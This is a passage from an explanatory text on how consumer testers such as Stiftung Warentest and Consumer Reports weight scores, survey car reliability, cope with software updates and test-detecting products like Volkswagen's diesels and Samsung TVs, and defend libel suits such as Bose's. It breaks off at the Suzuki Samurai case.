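The hand cream test shows how changing the weights can reorder a ranking. The Body Shop's hemp cream won because its care grade was excellent, despite a mediocre 3.1 for application. The table shows the averages of four creams, recalculated from their published grades, before and after ten percentage points of weight are moved from care to application.

| Cream | Care | Application | Average, care 40% and application 20% | Average, care 30% and application 30% |
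|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Body Shop | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.91 | 2.12 |
| Nivea | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Shiseido | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.04 | 2.06 |
| Kamill | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The winner drops to last of these four, and Nivea takes the lead. A shift of about five and a half points is enough for Nivea to overtake The Body Shop's cream. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, since someone who handles paper all day may care more about greasy fingers than about dry skin. All four creams are rated "good" under both sets.

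Rohn and Weihe looked for the same effect with much smaller changes. For each of ten Stiftung Warentest tests from March to June 2012, they had a program vary the weights at random a million times. No weight fell by more than one percentage point or rose by more than two. They chose these limits because nobody can give a technical reason for a weight of 20% instead of 19% or 22%, and testers mostly pick multiples of five or ten. For each test, they kept the variation that moved products the furthest on average.

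In the smartphone test, the new weights broke a two-way tie for first place, leaving the Samsung Galaxy Note alone in front, and moved the HTC Rhyme from joint third to sixth. The verbal grades changed much less. Even when Rohn and Weihe searched specifically for weights that would alter them, only three products in the ten tests moved to a different grade. One of those moves was important, though, because it downgraded the only "very good" product in its test to "good".

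These figures describe the worst case out of a million, so a typical small change would do less. The smartphone calculation also leaves out the knockouts, because the magazine did not print them exactly. For another test, the paper's table and text give different numbers of juices that moved. But a range of one or two points is much narrower than the range over which sensible people disagree, so shoppers should pay more attention to the verbal grade than to the exact rank. The 21 smartphones had only seven different grades, so many of the differences in rank were already tiny.

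### Repeating the calculation

Stiftung Warentest prints the weights, the separate grades and most of its knockout rules, so readers can check a result. Recalculating the overall grades for the hand creams gives the published figure for 13 of the 17 products. The other four come out a tenth of a grade better than published, which could be because the printed grades are rounded to one decimal place. Their verbal grades stay the same.

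Rounding matters more near the boundary between two grades. In the foundation's ketchup test of May 2019, the separate grades for Alnatura's organic ketchup average 1.535, which rounds to 1.5 ("very good"), but the foundation published 1.6 ("good"). Either overall grade is compatible with the printed figures, and only the foundation's unrounded figures could show which is right.

The printed rules can also leave out details needed to calculate a grade. For example, they do not say whether deductions or caps apply first. The hand lotion from Eos had an average of 2.69. It lost half a grade because users could get only 78% of it out of the packaging, and its "satisfactory" care grade of 3.0 also meant that its overall grade was capped at 3.0. Applying the deduction first gives 3.19, which is already worse than the cap, while applying the cap first gives 3.5. The published grade was 3.2, so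 the deduction came first. For the headphones, the magazine did not print the size of the deduction, although it referred readers to a fuller description of its methods online.

A reader who reproduces an overall grade checks only the last step of the grading. All 17 creams received exactly 1.0, 2.0 or 3.0 for care, which suggests that the foundation sorted the moisture measurements into broad bands. Care counts for 40% of the overall grade, so a difference of one band changes that grade by 0.4, twice the winner's lead over the next five creams. The printed description gives the measuring device and the number of volunteers, but not the limits of the bands.

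Which? publishes some of these limits. In a laptop review, it says that more than eight hours of battery life normally earns five stars and less than three hours earns one. It also publishes the weights it uses to score televisions, but a reader who has only the star ratings can only estimate the overall percentage.

Consumer Reports does not allow even that. *Rating Methods* says the organisation does not provide its exact formulae or weights for cars. The weights also vary by type of car, so rear-seat access, for example, barely affects a sports car's score. Outsiders can work out little from the printed ratings in Consumer Reports' *Buying Guide 2024*. Two air purifiers, from Winix and Levoit, differ in only one of seven five-step ratings, yet both score 76. Either that rating counts for very little, or rounding hides differences in the others, and the reader cannot tell which.

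TrueDelta, a rival car-data website, complained years ago that many car magazines publish the formula behind their comparisons while Consumer Reports does not. It accepted that Consumer Reports probably follows a clear procedure, but argued that outsiders cannot see it. Keeping the formula secret probably does little to stop manufacturers from designing for the score instead of the buyer, since Consumer Reports already briefs them on its scoring and gives them outlines of its tests. The secrecy also prevents subscribers from checking whether a car's rank depends on weights they would disagree with.

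## Car reliability ratings built from subscriber surveys

Consumer Reports can find out within weeks how a new car brakes and handles, but not whether its gearbox will last five years. It usually owns one car of each model, and most faults affect only a minority of cars, often after years of driving. As with dishwashers, it would need 59 cars to be fairly sure of catching a fault that affects 5% of a model, at a cost of about $2.4 million.

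Consumer Reports asks its members about the reliability of the cars they already own and drive. To test reliability on its own, its staff would have to drive the 59 cars for years, and a model might no longer be on sale by the time they had an answer. A laboratory can wear out a beard trimmer on a rig because the trimmer has one main job, but a car has thousands of parts, and heat, road salt, potholes and use age them at different speeds.

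### What members report

The survey covers the previous 12 months. In a guide published with its 2023 edition, Consumer Reports explains that members report problems they considered serious because of cost, failure, safety or time off the road. They include repairs under warranty but leave out accident damage and problems that arose solely from a recall. They tick trouble areas on a list and describe in their own words what went wrong.

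The latest edition, from December 2026, covers about 320,000 vehicles from model years 2000 to 2026 and a few early 2027 models, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Is The Only European Brand In Consumer Reports' Top 10* (2026). The previous year's edition covered 380,000. AutoInformed reports that Jake Fisher, who directs the organisation's car testing, called that the most for a very long time and mentioned changes that made the survey easier to complete.

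Earlier surveys were much larger. The 2004 results covered 675,000 vehicles, according to the car-industry trade publication AI Online, and Consumer Reports (2016) still covered more than half a million. Consumer Reports says that dropping the paper questionnaire in 2015 shrank the pool, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2016 survey was already online only.

### From trouble areas to one score

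The number of trouble areas depends on the car's powertrain. Consumer Reports' *Who Makes the Most Reliable New Cars?*, its article on the 2025 survey, lists 17 for petrol cars, 19 for hybrids, 20 for plug-in hybrids and up to 12 for electric cars, which have no engine or conventional gearbox.

Consumer Reports gives extra weight to major engine and transmission repairs, engine cooling, the drive system, electric motors and high-voltage batteries, because these faults are expensive and can take a car out of service. Broken trim and in-car electronics count for much less. It does not publish the exact weights for these areas or for the rest of its car scoring.

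It also adjusts for mileage, since cars that cover more miles usually have more problems. Suppose that in each of two models, 6% of low-mileage cars, 10% of medium-mileage cars and 20% of high-mileage cars have a fault. If half of one model's owners drive high mileages, 30% medium and 20% low, its raw problem rate is 14.2%. If 20% of the other model's owners drive high mileages, 30% medium and 50% low, its raw rate is 10%. Applying the same mix of mileages to both models, say a third in each group, gives both a rate of 12%.

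For each trouble area, Consumer Reports compares a model's problem rate with the average for all vehicles of that model year and gives it one of five ratings. The top four ratings cover equal ranges of problem rates, starting at zero, and the average falls in the middle of the third range, so each range must be 40% as wide as the average rate. If 3% of all owners report brake trouble, a model with a rate between 2.4% and 3.6% is rated average, and one with a rate above 4.8% gets the worst rating, even if 95% of its owners had no brake trouble.

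TrueDelta's *Doesn't Consumer Reports already tell me all I need to know?* complains that Consumer Reports' ratings are too vague, because "better than average" does not tell a buyer how often the car will need repair. The criticism is fair, though TrueDelta had a reason to stress it, since it ran a competing survey that promised figures such as extra trips to the garage. Consumer Reports does give some absolute figures in its guide. Just over 1% of owners of a 2022 Toyota Camry reported a problem, compared with 38% of owners of the Volvo XC60 plug-in hybrid, the worst 2022 model.

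### Predicting a new car's reliability

Predicted reliability is a forecast for a car now on sale, based on the record of earlier cars of the same model. Consumer Reports averages the model's overall reliability for the newest three model years, if the manufacturer has not changed the model significantly in that time. If the manufacturer redesigned the car during those years, Consumer Reports may use only one or two. It says that several years of data predict better than the latest year alone, which makes sense if much of the year-to-year change is chance.

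The result, from 1 to 100, counts toward the Overall Score along with the road test, owner satisfaction and safety. Consumer Reports calls predicted reliability and the road test "major components" of the score, and recommends the highest scorers in each category that meet its criteria. If reliability counted for 30%, a figure used here only for illustration, a car whose predicted reliability fell from 60 to 25 would lose 10.5 points overall even with the same road test score, which could easily put it below its rivals.

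### How much is chance

Very few of the 320,000 vehicles bear on any one prediction. Consumer Reports says it typically has 200 to 300 cars per model and model year, so a three-year average draws on perhaps 750. Its guide sets no fixed minimum sample size. Consumer Reports publishes a result only if it considers the sample large enough, and it may supplement a small sample with data from the rest of the brand or from similar models.

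The British and New Zealand testers do state a minimum sample size. Which? requires at least 40 cars for a result, and surveyed 60,448 owners in 2024. Consumer NZ surveyed 8,527 cars in late 2023 and analysed only makes and models with more than 30 cars, according to its *About our car reliability survey*.

Suppose Consumer Reports has 150 cars each of two models, and 12% of owners of the first and 18% of owners of the second report a problem. That is 18 cars against 27. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays from the truth by luck in who was sampled, is here

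√(0.12 × 0.88 / 150 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 150) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

The six-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the models were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven. Statisticians usually look for about two standard errors before they rule out chance. The table shows the same gap with other sample sizes.

| Cars of each model | Standard error of the gap | Six-point gap, in standard errors |
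|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.0 points | 0.8 |
| 150 | 4.1 points | 1.5 |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 1.9 |
| 750 | 1.8 points | 3.3 |

Pooling three model years therefore makes an uncertain difference fairly clear. With only 40 cars of each model, the British minimum, the same gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. The gap between the Camry and the Volvo is so large that even 40 cars of each would have been enough to tell them apart.

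Rankings make chance differences between models look meaningful. If 20 models all had a true problem rate of 15% and the survey covered 150 cars of each, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. Ratings for single trouble areas are even less certain. With 200 cars and an average problem rate of 3%, a model whose true rate was also 3% would fall outside the average range slightly more than half the time, unless Consumer Reports smooths the figures in a way its guide does not mention.

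In *2010 Consumer Reports Survey Analysis*, Karesh (2010), who ran TrueDelta, used Porsche as an example to argue against small samples. Karesh noted that Porsche had ranked second among brands and its Boxster had ranked as the most reliable car. Yet the 911 was the only 2009 Porsche with enough responses, and no 2010 Porsche had enough. The prediction for the 2011 Boxster therefore rested on a single model year, apparently 2008.

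Consumer Reports now appears to have a stricter rule for ranking brands. In 2025 it required data on at least two models from at least two of the most recent model years. Twelve brands, including Porsche, did not meet this requirement.

### Who answers, and what they consider a fault

A larger sample reduces chance error, but it does not correct for surveying an unrepresentative group. Consumer Reports acknowledges that its members are on average better educated and richer than the general population, and that answering is voluntary. Its guide does not give a response rate, but if the trade publication's figures for 2004 are right, between 7% and 14% of the five million subscribers polled answered. The estimate is a range because each subscriber could report on up to two vehicles.

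Consumer Reports replies that the survey is not aimed at people with a grievance about their car. The questionnaire also asks about services and a dozen other products, and many members return it with no car problems to report. Satisfied owners therefore do answer, but they may not answer as readily as dissatisfied ones.

In a comparison of models, though, a bias matters only if it differs between them. If annoyed owners of every model are equally keen to reply, all the problem rates rise and the order stays roughly the same. It would be more troubling if owners of different brands judged the same fault differently. Suppose 15% of the cars of each of two models develop an identical rattle. If 80% of the affected owners of one model report it and 60% of the other's do, the survey will show rates of 12% and 9%, and a larger sample would not remove this false gap.

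Consumer Reports answers that it asks whether specific problems occurred, not what owners think of their cars, so the type of person responding should matter less. This argument is good for a replaced gearbox but weaker for a rattle, because the questionnaire leaves each owner to decide whether a problem was serious. Someone who bought a car for its reputation might shrug off the noise or resent it more, so even the direction of the bias is unclear.

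Richer owners may also look after their cars better. The guide answers that problems are growing mainly in electronics, climate systems and power equipment, which maintenance does not affect. But the engine and transmission count for more in the score, and how owners treat the car can affect those.

### Models without a history

Consumer Reports predicts the reliability of a new or redesigned car from the manufacturer's track record, the previous generation or similar models that share components. These predictions help shoppers who cannot wait for survey results, but redesigned cars can score poorly at first. The Toyota Camry scored only 56 for reliability after its 2025 redesign, and 74 a year later. The Chevrolet Equinox, GMC Terrain and GMC Acadia, which General Motors redesigned for 2025, all scored well below average. Consumer Reports advises readers who want to avoid trouble not to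 buy an all-new or redesigned model.

If redesigned cars tend to be less reliable than their predecessors, forecasts based on the predecessors will tend to overestimate reliability. The guide does not say whether Consumer Reports lowers its forecasts to account for this.

A brand's record can also be a poor guide to a single model's reliability. In the 2026 results, BMW's electric i5 scored 77, while the plug-in hybrid 5 Series, which shares its platform, scored 40.

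Very new cars are also hard to rate because owners have had little time to find faults. TrueDelta complained that Consumer Reports had rated the Honda Ridgeline pickup "literally off the charts" when it was new, and that the score fell to average a year later. Consumer Reports had defended publishing such early results because they interested subscribers, and said that for some models the manufacturer's record would have led to the same rating.

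Consumer Reports leaves redesigned models out when it ranks brands. This avoids guesswork, but a brand can move up or down without any of its cars getting better or worse. Mazda fell eight places in 2025 partly because its dependable CX-5 was left out ahead of a redesign. Honda ranked first for the first time in 2026, and EcoloAuto's *Subaru en tête du classement de Consumer Reports* attributes some of the rise to Honda dropping the unreliable Prologue, an electric car.

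### Checking the survey against other evidence

Consumer Reports says its results agree well with other sources of repair and reliability information. It does not name the sources or give a figure for the agreement, so readers cannot judge the claim.

The best-known rival survey is the Vehicle Dependability Study by J.D. Power, a market research company. In 2026, owners of three-year-old cars reported 204 problems per 100 vehicles, most of them with infotainment, according to SlashGear's *Consumer Reports Stopped Recommending 18 Cars For 2026*. Consumer Reports' members also report many electronic faults, so the two surveys roughly agree on where cars go wrong, but this does not show whether they rank models in the same order. J.D. Power also seems to define a problem much more loosely, since it found an average of two problems per car, whereas Consumer Reports found that about 40% of owners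 of one of its worst models had none to report.

Both surveys depend on what owners choose to report, so they could agree and still share a bias. Warranty claims would be a better test, because a dealer records the repair even if the owner forgets it or doesn't think it serious. Carmakers hold those records but rarely publish them by model.

Carmakers sometimes confirm faults that members report. Owners of the Chevrolet Traverse, GMC Acadia and Buick Enclave reported trouble with all-wheel drive, and General Motors told its dealers in a bulletin that it had no permanent fix yet and that they should clear the fault code and return the car to its owner. Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, told Consumer Reports that it had fixed the problems with two of its models. These cases are good evidence that members report real defects, but much weaker evidence that the ranking is accurate, because nobody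 hears about the faults that members fail to report.

### When owners overturn a recommendation

Those General Motors and Genesis models were among 18 from 12 manufacturers that Consumer Reports stopped recommending for 2026, mainly over reliability. The petrol Equinox, the Ford Explorer and the Chrysler Pacifica lost their recommendations after owners reported transmission trouble, and Audi's electric Q4 e-tron lost its recommendation after owners reported electrical faults. Driving the cars on a test track was unlikely to reveal these problems. SlashGear notes that nearly all 18 had some trouble with in-car electronics or electrical accessories, so even problem areas with small weights in the ratings can add up.

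Owners' reports can keep a car off the recommended list for a long time and later help it, as happened with Tesla. Tesla's electric powertrains were often reliable, but owners complained of badly fitting panels and paint with hair embedded in it. Consumer Reports says reliability problems kept it from recommending the Model X, whose power-operated doors were especially prone to faults.

In 2025 members reported far fewer problems with Tesla's body hardware, paint and electrical accessories. The Model X rose to average reliability and the brand climbed from 17th to ninth. However, Tesla's newest model, the Cybertruck pickup, scored below average.

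## Rating products whose software changes after purchase

A dishwasher's rating stays roughly accurate for as long as shops sell that model, because buyers get the machine that the laboratory tested. Ratings of cars, laptops and televisions are less stable, because manufacturers can update the software on units they have already sold. An update may shorten a car's stopping distance, drain a laptop's battery faster or move a button, so a rating that was correct when published can suddenly become wrong.

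Testers cannot afford to retest every product after every update. If testing a phone costs €5,000, a comparison of 20 phones costs €100,000, and testing every version for a year costs €1.2 million if each phone is updated monthly. Testers therefore have to choose which updates to retest, and manufacturers influence the choice because they have reason to tell testers about updates that improve a product but not about those that slow it down. Unless testers go looking for bad updates, ratings will rise after updates more often than they fall, even if updates do as much harm as good.

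### The Tesla Model 3's brakes

In May 2018 Consumer Reports declined to recommend the Tesla Model 3, an electric saloon, partly because it needed 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. That was 7 feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup and 25 feet more than Tesla's Model X. The stiff ride and touch-screen controls also counted against the car.

The testers had reason to trust the figure. They braked hard from 60 mph several times, driving about a mile between stops to cool the brakes, according to Clean Fleet Report's *Seven-Feet Longer Stopping Distance Than a Ford F-150 Pickup*. The first stop took about 130 feet, close to the 133 feet Tesla claimed, but they could not repeat it, even after the brakes had cooled overnight. A second Model 3, borrowed from a private owner, gave almost identical results. *Car and Driver* had also found erratic braking, including one stop of 196 feet from 70 mph. Stopping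 distance grows with the square of speed, so the same deceleration from 60 mph would have taken 144 feet.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed the findings by phone with Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports. Tesla's engineers blamed the calibration of the brake control system, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018). Tesla began sending out new software on 25 May, according to Fortune (2018), and Musk expected it to shorten stops by about 20 feet in "repeated heavy braking events". His focus on repeated braking fits the testers' results, in which one short stop was followed by longer ones.

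After the update, Consumer Reports' car stopped in 133 feet, 19 feet shorter than before. If both versions slow at a constant rate from 60 mph, a car with the old software would still be moving at about 21 mph after 133 feet (60 × √(1 − 133/152)). The new distance was typical for a compact luxury car, and it raised the overall score enough for Consumer Reports to recommend the Model 3 on 30 May.

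Consumer Reports changed the score only after it tested the new software, and Tesla's mixed record supports that caution. In 2016 the company fixed a safety problem with its remote parking feature within a week of hearing about it from Consumer Reports. But some owners of its larger cars waited several months for automatic emergency braking, which was supposed to be standard equipment. Musk also promised that the Model 3 would brake better than any comparable car, and the car still did not do so after the update.

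The same update changed how drivers adjusted the mirrors and steering wheel. The testers thought this looked like an improvement but needed more time to evaluate it. For a while, the new score apparently combined braking results from the new software with ratings of the controls from the old software. Testers who recheck only what the manufacturer says it changed can miss other changes, including ones that make the product worse.

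Remote updates also make buying anonymously less of a protection for testers. By the time of the retest, Tesla knew that Consumer Reports owned a Model 3, and a manufacturer that knows this could in principle send special software to that one car. There is no sign that Tesla did, and Musk had announced an update for the whole fleet. A tester can rule this out by measuring a privately owned car after the update, as well as before it as Consumer Reports did.

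### The MacBook Pro's battery

Consumer Reports rejected and then recommended Apple's 2016 MacBook Pro laptop in much the same way, but the disputed fault appeared only under a test setting. Consumer Reports had bought three versions at retail. In its battery test, a laptop repeatedly loads ten web pages over WiFi from a server in the laboratory. The table shows the first results, from *Here's Why You Should Wait a Year for the New MacBook Pro* (Pressman, 2016), and the retest averages, from *Consumer Reports Now Recommends New MacBook Pro Following Retest* (Levytam, 2017). The Touch Bar is a narrow touch screen above the keyboard.

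| Model | First tests, hours | Average on retest, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 13-inch with Touch Bar | 16, 12.75 and 3.75 | 15.75 |
| 13-inch without Touch Bar | 19.5 and 4.5 | 18.75 |
| 15-inch | from 8 to 18.5 | 17.25 |

A laptop's battery life normally varies by less than 5% between runs, according to MacRumors (2016). The MacBooks' results varied far more, so Consumer Reports could not say what a buyer should expect. The first model's three runs averaged 10.8 hours, slightly more than the 10 hours Apple advertised, but one run lasted under four hours. Consumer Reports scored each laptop on its lowest result instead of its average, and for the first time it did not recommend a MacBook.

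Consumer Reports had looked for other explanations first. It repeated the tests on a newer version of macOS, 10.12.2, and saw no difference, according to MacTrast. One of its testers, Antonette Asedillo, got steadier results by resetting several stored settings, and Consumer Reports published her steps with a warning that they might not work. The resets may not have caused the improvement, since an intermittent fault often seems to disappear after whatever someone tries.

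*Obscure Software Bug Caused Consumer Reports MacBook Battery Problem* (Pressman, 2017) reports that Apple examined the test data over the holidays and traced the battery problem to its Safari web browser. Consumer Reports switches off the browser's cache, which stores pages already loaded, so that a laptop has to fetch each page again. This setting, meant for web developers, triggered a bug in how Safari reloaded icons on the new MacBooks. With the cache on, battery life was consistently long.

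Apple objected that customers do not use this setting. Consumer Reports replied that its test did not simulate daily use, and that switching off the cache gave consistent results across many laptops and made the batteries work harder. That is a good reason to use the setting when comparing laptops, but a weaker one for telling shoppers that a battery may die after four hours, when the cause was a bug few of them would trigger. However, many owners were also complaining about short battery life, and presumably most of them had never touched a developer setting. Consumer Reports said it was unclear whether Apple's fix would help them.

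Consumer Reports retested the same three machines with a trial version of macOS 10.12.3, according to Consumerist's *Apple Issues MacBook Pro Battery Fix In Response To Consumer Reports Testing* (2017). On 12 January 2017 it recommended all three. It let the first result stand because the batteries really had run down that fast.

Wilhelm pointed out in *MacBook Pro earns Consumer Reports recommendation after battery bug fix* that the public release of the fix was still several weeks away, although anyone could get it by joining Apple's trial programme. Consumer Reports was therefore recommending laptops based on software that most buyers did not yet have. That did little harm with a bug that appeared only when the cache was off, but doing the same with the Tesla's brakes would have been reckless.

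### Scoring security, support and versions

Tests of stopping distance and battery life revealed these two faults, but poor security may not affect any performance test until somebody exploits it. Consumer Reports' reviews did not regularly cover security or privacy until 2017, according to *Consumer Reports’ New Privacy and Security Review Standards* (2017), an article by the law firm ZwillGen. On 6 March that year Consumer Reports launched the Digital Standard, a published set of tests for connected products, apps and services. It had developed the standard with Disconnect, a privacy company, and two nonprofits, Ranking Digital Rights and the Cyber Independent Testing Lab.

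According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the standard is based on the ideas that products should be secure, preserve privacy and protect the idea of ownership, and that companies should act ethically. Each element of the standard has a criterion, which is the property to evaluate, and indicators that show whether a product meets it. For example, if the criterion were that strangers cannot get into a device, one indicator could be whether the owner must replace the factory password. When Consumer Reports and its partners first put the standard to practical use, on smart televisions, they checked more than 200 indicators for two dozen criteria.

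This approach suits products that change after purchase because it assesses the company as well as the device. Unlike a measurement of picture quality, a manufacturer's conduct gives some clue to what its next update will do. But companies can also rewrite their privacy policies, so testers have to repeat these checks too. Privacy and security can now make up a large part of a product's score at Consumer Reports.

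The end of software support is easier to predict than a bad update, and it makes a product worse without any change to the device. Suppose a phone costs €600 and gets security updates for five years from its launch. Someone who buys it at launch pays €120 for each supported year, while someone who buys it two years later for €450 pays €150. A tester that scores the length of support should therefore count the years remaining at purchase and lower the score as that number falls.

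Readers also need to know which software a result describes. Consumer Reports updates every laptop's operating system before testing it. This is fair to each laptop, but two laptops in the same table may have run versions released months apart. Printing the version and test date beside each result would show this, and would help owners who had put off an update tell whether a rating applied to their laptop. After the Model 3 retest, Consumer Reports put a dated notice at the top of its earlier article with a link to the new verdict, and said it would keep changing scores as updates arrived.

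Testers could save money by repeating one quick measurement and running the full test programme only if the result changes. At €250 per phone, a monthly check of 20 phones would cost €60,000 a year instead of €1.2 million. It would catch unannounced bad updates, at least in the properties it covers. Testers would have to keep their samples, so one that auctions them off, as Consumer Reports does, loses some of its ability to notice later changes.

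### Products that recognise a test

The MacBook happened to perform worse in the laboratory than in ordinary use, but some manufacturers have written software that makes a product perform better in the laboratory. Regulators measure a car's exhaust gases on rollers, where its driven wheels turn while the other two stand still. According to Consumer Reports, most new cars have a legitimate test mode because stability control could mistake this for a skid. Volkswagen used its test mode to cheat on emissions tests.

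Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests by monitoring the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced them in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and that about 590,000 vehicles in the US were affected.

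Consumer Reports had recommended two of the diesels, the Jetta and the Passat, but in 2015 it suspended both recommendations until it could retest repaired cars, because a repair might make them slower or increase their fuel use. It also drove two Jettas on the road in what it believed was the test mode. According to autoevolution, fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon in the 2011 car and from 53 to 50 in the 2015 car. Green Car Reports cautioned that Consumer Reports could not be certain the mode was active, but acceleration was also slightly slower, which suggests that it was. Part of the cars' fuel economy in normal driving therefore seems to have come from weaker emissions controls.

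The equivalent cue for a television is the shape of the test pattern. Reviewers show a bright rectangle, or window, usually filling 10% of the screen, and measure it in steps from black to white and in several colours. In 2022 Vincent Teoh of the review channel HDTVTest found that a Samsung S95B was accurate at the usual window sizes of 5%, 10% and 20% but not at others. The review site FlatpanelsHD found similar behaviour in another model, the QN95B, where a 9% window was enough to reveal the normal picture (quoted in Gruber, 2022). The FPS Review's *Samsung Caught Cheating in TV Benchmarks* reported that the QN95B also briefly raised its peak brightness during measurements, from about 1,300 to 2,300 nits, the unit of screen brightness.

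FlatpanelsHD called this deliberate cheating. Display Daily's *A Testing Scandal or Just 'Early Days'?* suggested instead that Samsung might have had time to calibrate the picture at only a few fixed sizes. That could explain the good accuracy at 5%, 10% and 20%, but it fits less well with the burst of extra brightness during measurements. Samsung said it stood by its televisions, according to SamMobile (2022), and promised an update, according to Android Authority. Either way, a reviewer who used only the standard sizes would have misjudged the picture people get when they watch a film.

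Buying at retail does not help here, because units in ordinary showrooms carried the same software. Besides buying anonymously, testers have to disguise the test so that the software does not detect it.

### Varying the test

The EPA responded to Volkswagen's cheating by making its tests less predictable. In September 2015 it told manufacturers that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any car under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use (EPA, 2015). Software that recognises one fixed routine cannot easily detect such tests.

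Television testers can do something similar by choosing window sizes at random. If a set recognises windows of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the tester picks a whole percentage from 1 to 20, the chance of picking a recognised size is 3 in 20, or 15%. If the tester picks two different sizes, the chance that the set recognises both is 3/20 × 2/19, or about 1.6%. A manufacturer could respond with software that recognises any plain rectangle on a dark background, and the tester would then need scenes from real films.

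Varying a test makes products harder to compare if, for example, each television is measured at a different window size. A tester can avoid this by choosing one size at random and using it for every model in the comparison, or by publishing the standard test's results in the table and using the varied test as a check. A large gap between the two results is worth publishing too. The tester can still print the full method afterwards, as long as the next comparison uses new values.

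Stiftung Warentest buys its samples before sending out the test programme, but a manufacturer could still tune a connected television for the test through a software update a week later. The foundation could withhold the exact test values until the measurements are over, or disconnect the samples before it sends out the programme, though some products barely work offline. A cheaper check is to buy one more unit after the measurements and see whether it behaves the same way.

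## When manufacturers sue over a bad rating

Tesla and Apple responded to bad results by changing their software, and Consumer Reports then changed its ratings. Other manufacturers have sued instead. They have rarely won much, but even a failed suit can cost a tester millions, so it matters what a manufacturer has to prove and how early a judge can end a weak case.

### A violin that wandered about the room

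The leading American case began with a phrase about the Bose 901 loudspeaker system. Consumers Union, as Consumer Reports was called until 2012, reviewed the system in a May 1970 magazine article on 24 loudspeakers. Most cost between $80 and $150 each. The Bose 901 system cost $476, but the engineers included it because of its reputation and its maker's unusual claims. Each cabinet had one driver (the part that produces the sound) facing the listener and eight facing the wall behind it, so most of the sound arrived as a reflection.

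The review, which Judge Julian reproduced in full in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers U. of US, Inc* (1981), was mixed. It praised the bass and described a dramatic sense of space, but reported that individual instruments "seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and tended to wander about the room" and that a violin appeared to be ten feet wide. It advised readers to listen for themselves and put off buying until the novelty had worn off.

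Consumers Union refused Bose's demand for a retraction, and in February 1971 Bose sued it for product disparagement, a claim for money lost through a false statement about a company's goods. The company's founder, Amar Bose, told the consumer electronics trade magazine TWICE that his 37 employees had voted unanimously to sue after he warned them that doing nothing would "probably kill us".

The disputed phrase, about wandering instruments, came from the least formal part of the testing. In the main listening test, panellists compared hidden loudspeakers with a reference. To judge whether instruments seemed to wander, the senior engineer Arnold Seligson and his assistant Alan Lefkow played records for several hours and noted their impressions. Seligson had chosen himself and Lefkow as the listeners.

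Seligson also had a possible conflict of interest, because he was granted a patent on a loudspeaker he had co-invented while the tests were under way. Bose hired a private detective, who posed as an agent for a possible licensee and paid Seligson and his co-inventor $2,000 towards a working model. But when the statistics from the main listening test put the Bose 901 in the middle group for accuracy, Seligson moved it up because he thought the test had been unfair to it. This makes it unlikely that he was trying to harm a rival.

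Julian heard 19 days of testimony without a jury and ruled in January 1981, almost ten years after Bose had sued. He sided with Consumers Union on most points, including the ten-foot violin, since no reader would think the instrument had grown. But he found the phrase about the sound wandering around the room false and damaging. Both engineers had testified that the sound moved along the wall between the loudspeakers, which happens to some extent with any stereo pair. Julian reasoned that readers would think nothing of that but would be put off by a violin that roamed the room.

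### What "actual malice" means

Bose had to prove "actual malice" as well as falsehood. The Supreme Court set this requirement for public officials who sue over false statements in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and later extended it to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was true, and has little to do with spite. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a stricter standard than in most civil cases.

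Julian classed Bose as a public figure and applied the same test to product reviews. He reasoned that a product's reputation matters less than a person's, and that a manufacturer loses only money and can usually answer its critics in public. Buyers also need information about products, especially about health and safety.

Bose won at trial. Seligson testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall, but Judge Julian found this "impossible to believe", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, and concluded that the magazine had published the phrase with actual malice. An appeal court reversed the ruling. It held that if such imprecision were enough, actual malice would "require little more than proof of falsity", the lawyer James Goodale reported in a 1983 column.

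The Supreme Court then had to decide how freely appeal judges could overrule a trial judge on this point. Appeal judges normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong, because the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), six of the nine justices agreed that Consumers Union should win. The majority held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice with convincing clarity. They can defer to the trial judge on which witnesses were truthful, but whether the proof is strong enough to remove constitutional protection from a statement is a question of constitutional law. If trial judges and juries had the last word, some might punish speech that the Constitution protects.

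The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Seligson's explanation was not credible, but disbelieving a witness does not normally prove the opposite of what he said. He may have been trying, years later, to defend a badly chosen phrase, which did not show that he had known it was wrong in 1970. The Court held that describing a sound that moved back and forth as moving around the room fell "easily within the breathing space" that free speech needs.

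Justices Rehnquist and O'Connor objected that actual malice concerns what was in an author's mind, which is an ordinary question of fact. They had a point, since appeal judges read a transcript and cannot watch the witnesses testify. But a wrong finding of malice harms the publisher and also discourages others from publishing, and review by other judges makes such mistakes less likely.

The trial judge had ruled against Bose on most of its complaints, and the malice dispute in the Supreme Court concerned a single phrase, although Amar Bose later claimed that the Court had "said everything in the review was false". The case left testers uncertain whether manufacturers suing over a product review must always meet the actual malice test. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, points out that the company never contested on appeal that the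 test applied, so the Supreme Court did not decide the question.

### The Suzuki Samurai

In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" because it "rolls over too easily". Consumers Union's magazine, Consumer Reports, repeated the criticism in its 60th anniversary issue in January 1996, and Suzuki sued that April. Suzuki asked for $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*.

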